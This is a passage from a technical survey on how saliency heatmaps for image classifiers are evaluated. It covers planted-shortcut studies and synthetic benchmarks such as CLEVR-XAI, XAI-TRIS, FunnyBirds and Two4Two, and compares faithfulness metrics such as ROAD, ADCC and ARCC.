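In all these tests, the experimenter knows where the evidence is, but a user who inspects heatmaps for shortcuts usually doesn't, and may have no image that contains the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

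The planted feature works as a trigger, a pattern that switches the prediction to a particular class. To confirm this, the team added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class. For a normal network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every class and all three features.

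They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of similarity in local structure. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
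| Shortcut network against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight a visible tag when the network uses it (first row) and nearly as much when the network does not (second row). On dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the tag more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even on images that contained it.

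Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that a user who has only untagged images would get no warning from the maps, but the numbers don't support this well. The paper's rule of thumb treats similarities between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak, so the two networks' maps differed noticeably for three of the four methods. The paper lacks a comparison between two normal networks, which would show how much maps differ anyway.

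The user study is more informative. The team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the shortcut network was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps lowered the rating but did not lead people to reject the network. Telling people about the possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating any further. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and saw explanations from TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to a concept that the user has named.

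Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example of theirs, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the comparison in the first row, almost as high as the 1.000 of an ideal heatmap. They proposed a different test:

1. Train 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without.
2. Compute heatmaps for 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network produced it.
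3. Test the classifier on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 means that it found no useful information.

Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered solids. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right even for images that lacked the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

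The two papers are compatible, because heatmaps can contain traces of a shortcut that people can't see. But Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so the shortcut was already known. A user with one network has no such training set. Also, neither dataset contains photographs.

### Edited regions in photographs

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, July 2026) tested heatmaps on a practical problem. Online marketplaces may refund a customer based on a photograph, which AI can now forge. A detector flags suspicious photographs, and a heatmap is supposed to show why it flagged them.

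The first detector also relied on a shortcut, the difference in file format. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 when the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. Converting the generated test images to WebP lowered the score to 0.7254. Retraining on images converted this way only taught the detector to recognise the conversion. Applying the same final compression to both real and generated images worked much better.

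The team tested the heatmaps on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. The region the tool was asked to change serves as the reference, so nobody has to mark it afterwards. The comparison includes three maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges of the image. The table gives some results for 200 edited photographs. The first column is how much more the detector's score drops after blurring the highlighted regions than after blurring random ones. Pixel precision is the average precision of the map's ranking in identifying the edited pixels.

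| Map | Drop beyond random | Pixel precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edges | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| The team's own combination of three maps | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.183 | 0.205 |

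When maps are scored only on location, a blob in the centre of the image ties with the best method and the edge map scores highest in the pointing game, although neither contains any information about the detector. The blurring test distinguishes both from occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Of the 15 attribution methods, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated images. No variant of Grad-CAM beat it on either set, but the detector is built on a transformer, so this result may not apply to CNNs.

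The reference region is also less certain than that of a pasted dog. With one of the three editing tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region the tool had been asked to change. More importantly, the detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so it may not have used the edit in most of them. An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no attribution method beat the random map on it. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector. The ranking also depends on the fill, since replacing regions with the mean colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for the team's own segment-based methods on the earlier detector.

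## Benchmarks made from drawn and rendered images

An experimenter who edits photographs controls only the edit and often has to rely on hand-drawn outlines. A program that draws or renders the whole image places every object, so it can output an exact mask of each one. It can also change a single factor, such as an animal's colour or beak shape, and render the same scene again. Generative models such as diffusion models could produce more realistic pictures, but they give less control. In Kuturin and colleagues' study, for example, some AI edits spilled outside the requested region.

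The program also assigns the label, so the benchmark's designers know which features predict it, but not which of those features a trained network uses. Some benchmarks reduce this uncertainty by including few features that predict the label. Others compute the label with a formula and train the network until it makes almost no mistakes. Still others measure how the network responds when one factor changes.

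### CLEVR-XAI: questions about rendered shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) builds on CLEVR, a program that renders simple solids on a grey surface and generates questions about them. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. A good attribution method has to produce different maps for the same image when the questions depend on different objects.

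CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each. Its masks come from a second rendering of every scene, with the lights off and a unique colour for each object. It has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve counting, comparisons and positions.

For complex questions, it is debatable which objects are relevant. Each question comes with a short program that finds the answer step by step. Suppose a question is about the objects that are the same size as the shiny sphere. The program selects the shiny objects, then the sphere among them, then the other objects of that size. Arras and colleagues offer four masks:

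| Mask | Objects it includes in the example |
|---|---|
| Unique | The sphere |
| Unique and first non-empty | The sphere and the other objects of its size |
| Union | All of these and the remaining shiny objects |
| All objects | Everything except the background |

They score maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the energy share from the location tests, with an exact mask instead of a box. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and measures how many lie inside it:

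$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap \text{mask}|}{K}, \qquad K = |\text{mask}|$$

If a map highlights half of the object and nothing else, its mass accuracy is 1, but its rank accuracy may be about 0.5.

The network, a small CNN followed by layers that compare pairs of positions, answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. These are the average scores on its correct answers:

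| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These are best-case results, because the team tried several settings and up to ten ways of merging the three colour channels for each method, then reported whichever scored highest on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with black. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. This tuning would not have been possible without the masks.

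The choice of baseline also helps explain why Integrated Gradients does so well on the "all objects" mask. The baseline is the average colour, which is grey like the background, so the background gets almost no attribution regardless of how the network uses it.

Grad-CAM scores poorly partly because of small targets. Its mass accuracy rises to 0.29 on targets of more than 1,000 pixels. Arras and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the averaging of gradients.

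All of this assumes that the network bases its answer on the target object. The background is a plain surface in every image, so it should not reveal the answer. Objects often overlap, which makes it harder to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. To check the assumption, the team separately examined questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy hardly changed (0.87 instead of 0.85), and the team concluded that the network uses the target object for other questions too.

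This check is partly circular, since it relies on the heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to test. The network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere among the other objects. If it does so partly by ruling out a large cyan sphere, a map that highlights both spheres could be correct. Removing the large sphere and repeating the question would have tested this, but the team deliberately used only unmodified images. They acknowledge that an object's shadow, which the masks leave out, can reveal its shape.

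### XAI-TRIS: shapes on noise

CLEVR's plain background leaves little room for suppressor variables. Clark and colleagues designed XAI-TRIS to include them. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain a T or an L made of four square blocks. For most tasks, the program adds the shape $a$ to a background $\eta$:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, \eta$$

The larger α is, the more visible the shape. There is one linear task and three nonlinear ones:

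| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape multiplies the background |
| Moving | A T or an L, at a random position and rotated by a multiple of 90° |
| XOR | Both shapes are always present and are added or subtracted; the class depends on whether their signs match |

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the correct region includes both places where a shape can appear, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. In the XOR task, neither shape by itself gives any information about the class, but Clark and colleagues count both as relevant because the rule that generates the labels uses both.

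The background is independent noise, blurred noise or a photograph. Blurring creates the suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the network can use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it.

The team compared sixteen attribution methods on up to three kinds of network, using 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They also scored four maps that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself. No attribution method was consistently best, and most did worse on blurred noise than on independent noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to ignore suppressors, did well on the linear and XOR tasks but poorly when the shapes moved. A simple edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and XOR tasks when the background was blurred.

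That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because blurred noise has no sharp edges and an edge detector therefore finds little except the shape. A faithful map would also lose points for showing the suppressors. The moving shapes were unusually easy to see, because the team raised α until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy. On independent noise, this took an α of 0.575, compared with 0.03 for the linear task.

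One of the scores is also hard to read. It treats the map as a pile of earth, calculates the cheapest way to move it onto the correct region, and divides the cost by the largest distance in the image:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of moving the map onto the correct region}}{\text{largest distance between two pixels}}$$

Suppose half of the attribution lies 9 pixels from where it belongs and the rest is correctly placed. The attribution must then move 4.5 pixels on average. The largest possible distance is about 89 pixels, so the score is 0.95, although half of the map is wrong. XAI-TRIS therefore also reports mass accuracy, which would be 0.5 if the misplaced half lies outside the shape. Neither score heavily penalises a map for leaving out part of the shape, because a network may use only some of the evidence.

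### Artificial brain lesions

Medical researchers have used the same approach to draw lesions on real brain scans. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) made 60,000 images for each of two backgrounds: slices of healthy brains and computer-generated noise in the shape of a brain. One class had two small round lesions and the other had none. The lesions were identical in both sets.

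The heatmaps depended strongly on the background. The plain gradient and basic LRP gave clearer maps on the scans, while PatternAttribution gave clearer maps on the noise. Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet largely reproduced the background, which was unrelated to the label. On images without lesions, some methods highlighted spots that looked like lesions.

Budding and colleagues attribute the differences to the background because everything else was the same. But they had to train a separate network for each background, and average accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on scans. The two networks may have learned different ways to find the lesions, so the experiment can't separate the background's effect on the heatmap from its effect on the network.

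In a later dataset, from *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), every image has three to five lesions, and the network has to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. A program makes the lesions by blurring random noise and turning it into blobs. It multiplies the scan by the blobs, and adds them to a black image to get the mask. A single parameter controls how white the lesions are, and therefore how hard the task is. The training set has 24,924 slices from people who do not appear in the test set.

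According to *EXACT* (2024), a platform that collects such benchmarks, the main result was that explanations were better when the team had pre-trained more of the network and when the pre-training used the same kind of brain images. The heatmaps may have improved because the network relied more on the lesions, rather than because the attribution method became more faithful. The mask also covers whole lesions, but a network could tell regular from irregular shapes mostly by their outlines.

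*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses these lesions at 128 × 128 pixels and treats the masks, which mark exactly where the lesions are, as exact ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues make a similar assumption for their geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes.

### Labels from a known formula

If a formula computes the label from the image, and a network reproduces the formula almost perfectly, the formula may also show how much each pixel contributed. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) applied this idea to geoscience, where CNNs detect patterns such as clouds and weather fronts. Its 65 × 65 pixel images contain circles and squares of random sizes, and the label is the shape that covers more pixels in total. For the class "more circles", with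 a blank image as the baseline, pixels in circles contribute positively, pixels in squares negatively, and the background not at all.

The team trained a CNN on 450,000 images, far more than most geoscientists have, because they wanted the network to be as close to the formula as possible. It was more than 99% accurate on new images. In the examples they examined, the maps had roughly these correlations with the correct map:

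| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP with different rules for convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same, spreading relevance evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.1–0.2 |

Mamalakis and colleagues say that the best and worst methods were the same across many images, but they don't show those results. The version of LRP in the last row ignores negative inputs, so it gives circles and squares the same sign. A nearly identical version performed best on CLEVR-XAI, whose masks have no signs.

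They also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate. For a unit in the first layer with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, the new constant is

$$b' = b + \sum_i w_i$$

The network's output stays the same. Suppose a unit has a single input of 1, a weight of 2 and no constant. It outputs 2, and Input×Gradient gives the input a score of 2. After the shift, the input is 0, the constant is 2 and the output is still 2, but the score is 0. In the experiment, Input×Gradient and most versions of LRP no longer highlighted the inside of the shapes. Integrated Gradients had the same problem because its baseline was still 0. Moving the baseline to −1 along with the image would have fixed this. A change of units, such as from kelvin to degrees Celsius, can therefore change a heatmap without changing any prediction.

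Even if a network is nearly perfect, the map used as the correct answer may be wrong for some pixels. For example, the network could calculate a square's area from the length of its sides, so the pixels in the middle would hardly matter.

The correct map of Mamalakis and colleagues contains only signs. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, wanted exact values. They drew 50,000 training images with circles, squares and crosses, at most two of each, and made a second set with circles of three brightnesses. The simplest label is a weighted sum of how often each pattern appears, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

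$$y = 0.55\, g_1 + 0.27\, g_2 + 0.18\, g_3$$

Each pattern's weight is its correct importance. Another version replaces each $g_i$ with $\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2} g_i)$, and a third turns the task into classification.

To check these values, the team compared them with explanations from a modified LIME that hides every combination of objects. The two agreed closely, both for the formulas and for CNNs trained on them. Agreement is expected for the weighted sum, because LIME fits a weighted sum. The results are good evidence that the CNNs learned something close to the formulas, but weaker evidence that the weights are the only correct answer.

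For example, suppose an image in the sine version has two circles, where $g_1$ is 0.5 for one circle and 1 for two. The first circle adds 0.389 to the label and the second adds 0.161. Removing either circle from the full image lowers the label by 0.161, but Shapley values split the total of 0.55 equally and give each circle 0.275.

### Two4Two: changing one attribute at a time

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) generates images for experiments with people. It renders two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with a spine of four blocks and four more blocks for legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The experimenter can set the colour of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and position, and can correlate any of these with the class.

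Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built two biases into a dataset for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. Its two classes, Peekies and Stretchies, differ in leg position, which runs from 0 to 1. Peekies lie below 0.52 and Stretchies above 0.48, so leg position doesn't reveal the class between those values. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the network distinguish them. Block shape differed between the classes only where leg position already determined the class, so it added no information.

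They then measured what the network had learned by rendering pairs of images that differed in one attribute:

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in the logit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

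$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the logit change that a straight line through the data explains. It is high if changing the attribute consistently moves the logit in one direction. The network used the shape of the blocks even though it didn't need to, which nobody could have known from the generator alone. But changing the shape flipped only slightly more predictions than changing the bending, which was unrelated to the class. Only $R^2$ clearly separates the two, so whether an attribute counts as relevant depends on the measure.

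These measurements describe attributes rather than pixels. A block's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the block can't show which one the network used. Sixt and colleagues chose overlapping attributes like these to make the test hard for heatmaps, and tested two other kinds of explanation in their user study.

In the 2021 study, 30 people had looked at a grid of images sorted by the network's score. Of these, 83% recognised that the network used the legs, but only 43% noticed a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. The main 2022 study recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, after seeing one of the following:

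- a similar grid of sorted images
- counterfactuals, altered versions of an image that show what would raise or lower the score
- concepts, groups of images with highlighted regions that match a pattern in the network's activations

| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
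| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but also changed the background slightly, which led some to think the background mattered. Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. People did far worse with concepts, partly because the highlighted region often contained the whole animal, so they couldn't tell which attribute it referred to. Heatmaps would probably cause the same confusion, though the study did not include them.

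### FunnyBirds: a bird in five parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use re-rendering to test heatmaps directly. They are the team that later developed IDSDS. Their dataset consists of cartoon-like birds, each with a neutral body and five parts. There are 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which makes

$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 9 \times 6 = 2{,}592$$

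possible birds. The team picked 50 of these at random as classes and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

To measure how much a part matters, the program renders the bird again without it and records the drop in the logit. This image would also be unfamiliar to the network if it had been trained only on complete birds, so the program removes a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts may fit several classes, and the training treats all of them as equally correct. If the remaining parts fit four classes, for example, the network should give each a probability of 25%. The network can't classify birds without any parts better than by guessing, which confirms that the background contains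 no information about the class.

Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution within each part and evaluate the result in three ways.

**Correctness** compares the same two rankings as IDSDS, by attribution and by logit drop, but for parts instead of patches. With $\rho_n$ for the Spearman correlation on image $n$, the score is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

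An average correlation of 0.9, for example, gives a score of 0.95. A score of 0.5 means that the rankings are unrelated.

**Completeness** requires a decision about which parts the map marks as important. A part counts if its share of the attribution exceeds a threshold, which the software sets to get the best balance between the following tests:

- Do the marked parts cover a set that is enough to identify the class?
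- Does the prediction stay the same if only the marked parts remain?
- Does the prediction change if the marked parts disappear?
- Does the map avoid marking parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%?

The last test counts for half of the score, because a map that marked everything would do well on the others.

**Contrastivity** uses two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. Each class's map should give more attribution to that class's pair than the other class's map does. A random map would score about 0.5.

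### Scores for 24 combinations

Six methods work on all three of the standard networks. Each cell gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity, in that order:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.97, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.87, 0.53, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63, 0.74 |
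| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91, –, – | 0.86, –, – | 0.90, –, – |

LIME has only one score because the team used a version that marks each pixel as either important or not. The other six combinations involve particular networks:

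| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| LRP adapted to transformers, ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| B-cos version of ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| X-DNN, a ResNet-50 without constant terms | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Attention Rollout, ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| ProtoPNet, which compares patches with training images | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

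Correctness scores are the lowest in almost every case. On ResNet-50, the general methods score between 0.53 and 0.59, corresponding to average rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. Their maps often show which parts matter but reveal very little about which matter most. Taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients slightly more complete but less contrastive on all three networks, presumably because negative scores help identify parts that belong to other classes.

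ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 means its ranking tends to be the reverse of the measured one. The exact masks help explain this. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched with a training image, only 510 touched the same part of the bird in both images, and 26.3% of the patches it extracted didn't touch any part.

Small differences in the tables are not meaningful, because retraining the same network changed the average of the three scores by up to 0.04, and some of the individual completeness tests by up to 0.13 on the transformer. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed the average by less than 0.01. Adding photographic backgrounds and textured parts also made little difference to the scores, unlike what Budding and colleagues found with brain scans.

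### What removing one part can miss

FunnyBirds measures how important each part is by testing the network itself, but like IDSDS, it removes only one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't necessarily process the parts separately.

The dataset's design makes this problem worse. With 50 classes drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, about two thirds of the classes should differ from every other class in at least two parts. A bird from one of these classes is still identifiable after losing any single part, and the training rewards the network for continuing to recognise it. Removing each of the five parts may still change the logit slightly, but ranking the parts by these small changes may not reveal much about how the network recognises the bird. Some of the low correctness scores may therefore be due to faults in the reference ranking rather than in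 the heatmaps.

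## Whether the benchmarks agree and whether their rankings carry over

Grad-CAM did well on grids of photographs, came last on CLEVR-XAI, and ranked first on the incremental deletion test but not on IDSDS. These results come from different studies with different networks and software, so they can't show why the rankings differ. Several larger comparisons have run many tests on the same heatmaps and repeated the tests on other networks and datasets.

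### One set of heatmaps, many metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues published the largest benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics: eleven for faithfulness, six for robustness (how little a map changes when the image changes slightly) and three for complexity. For images, it uses two CNNs and a transformer on ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs. Including 3D data, it has 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

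These are the ranks of six methods on six of the faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | Region perturbation | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
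| Grad-CAM | 9 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

Faithfulness correlation hides random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with their attribution. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark removes. Region perturbation removes whole squares, much as occlusion does, so it favours occlusion. Pixel flipping removes finer detail, which an occlusion map doesn't have. But pixel flipping and deletion both remove the highest-ranked pixels step by step, and Integrated Gradients still came tenth on one and first on the other. The details of the calculation must matter too, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

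Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across the metrics than random ranks would. For faithfulness, they did in 44% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the metrics agree to some extent, but often not clearly.

Some of this agreement is about maps that were bound to be poor. LATEC gave LIME and KernelSHAP only 10 masked copies of each image, whereas the standard LIME software makes 1,000. Ten copies are too few to determine a weight for each of the roughly 200 grid squares being scored, so the low ranks of both methods are weak evidence against the methods themselves.

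In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) compared metrics on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations. Versions of the same metric with different fills agreed much better, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. They calculated the correlations between scores separately for each method and then averaged over the methods, so two metrics could disagree about which images have good maps and still agree about which method is best on average.

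They also checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Most metrics had a low alpha, so a ranking based on a few images is unreliable. A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is noisy, though, because the best method may really differ between images.

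*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes that existing evaluations don't provide a fair or meaningful comparison. This conclusion is too broad, since some metrics do reject maps known to be worthless.

### Worthless maps with good scores

Domeniconi and colleagues used such maps to test the metrics. One popular metric, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map $M$, so that only highlighted regions stay fully visible, and measures how far the class probability falls:

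$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x \odot M)\big)}{f_c(x)}$$

The paper's formula has the masked image's probability in the denominator, but this must be a mistake, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would then count as a drop of 200%. Lower scores are better, and a map of all ones gets a perfect score of 0 because it hides nothing.

An existing composite metric, ADCC, tries to prevent this by adding two components. Complexity (Cmx) is the average value of the map. Coherency (Chn) is the correlation between the map and a new map that the same method computes for the masked image. ADCC takes the harmonic mean, which is low if any component is low:

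$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Chn}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Cmx}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Domeniconi and colleagues scored three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks:

- random values between 0 and 1
- 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1
- 1 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0

The second map contains no information about the image or the network, but its Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods. Multiplying an image by 0.5 only makes it fainter, so the network may still recognise it. Coherency is 1 because the map is always the same, and complexity is 0.5. If the drop is 0.1, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73.

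The team's own metric, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Chn}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Cmx}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ROAD here is the class probability after removing the lowest-ranked pixels minus the probability after removing the highest-ranked ones. It is averaged over four removal amounts, from 20% to 80% of the image. The second trivial map ranks nearly all pixels equally, so its ROAD score should be close to zero. If it is 0.01, ARCC falls to 0.03. In the experiment, all three trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

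ARCC also has weaknesses. Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, which makes the map more diffuse but preserves the ranking of the pixels. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They see this sensitivity as an advantage, but it also lets someone raise the score without changing the ranking. Suppose a map has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.5, which give it an ARCC of 0.59. Raising every value to the eighth power lowers complexity from 0.5 to 0.11, and ARCC rises to 0.71 if coherency stays the same.

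The formula also fails when a component is negative. ROAD is negative if a map ranks the pixels backwards, and a ROAD of −0.2, a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5 give an ARCC of −1.5.

### Shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pictures

A metric must at least reject worthless maps. To find out which metric best tracks the quality of real maps, Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the training and test sets use different background pictures. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and some are very small.

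The mask of the shape, $G$, serves as the correct map. The team ran ten attribution methods on four networks and measured the cosine similarity between each map and the mask:

$$\text{sim}(M, G) = \frac{M \cdot G}{\lVert M \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$$

They then correlated each metric's scores with these similarities. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On the FunnyBirds dataset, where they used the benchmark's own score as the reference, ARCC and ROAD were nearly tied, and Average Drop again had the lowest correlation.

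ARCC's lead on the *Waldo* images may partly come from the reference score, cosine similarity, which rewards compact maps when the shapes are small. For example, a uniform map scores only 0.2 if the shape covers 4% of the image. ARCC's complexity term also rewards compactness, but ROAD doesn't. That would explain why the lead disappeared on FunnyBirds, whose score compares whole parts of a bird.

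### What 99% accuracy proves

The mask is the correct answer only if the network relies on the whole shape and nothing else. Domeniconi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because their networks reached about 99% test accuracy and the backgrounds don't predict the class.

If the six classes are equally common, a network that ignored the filling could get at most 50% of the images right, and one that used only the filling at most 33%. The networks are more accurate than that, so they must use both the outline and the filling.

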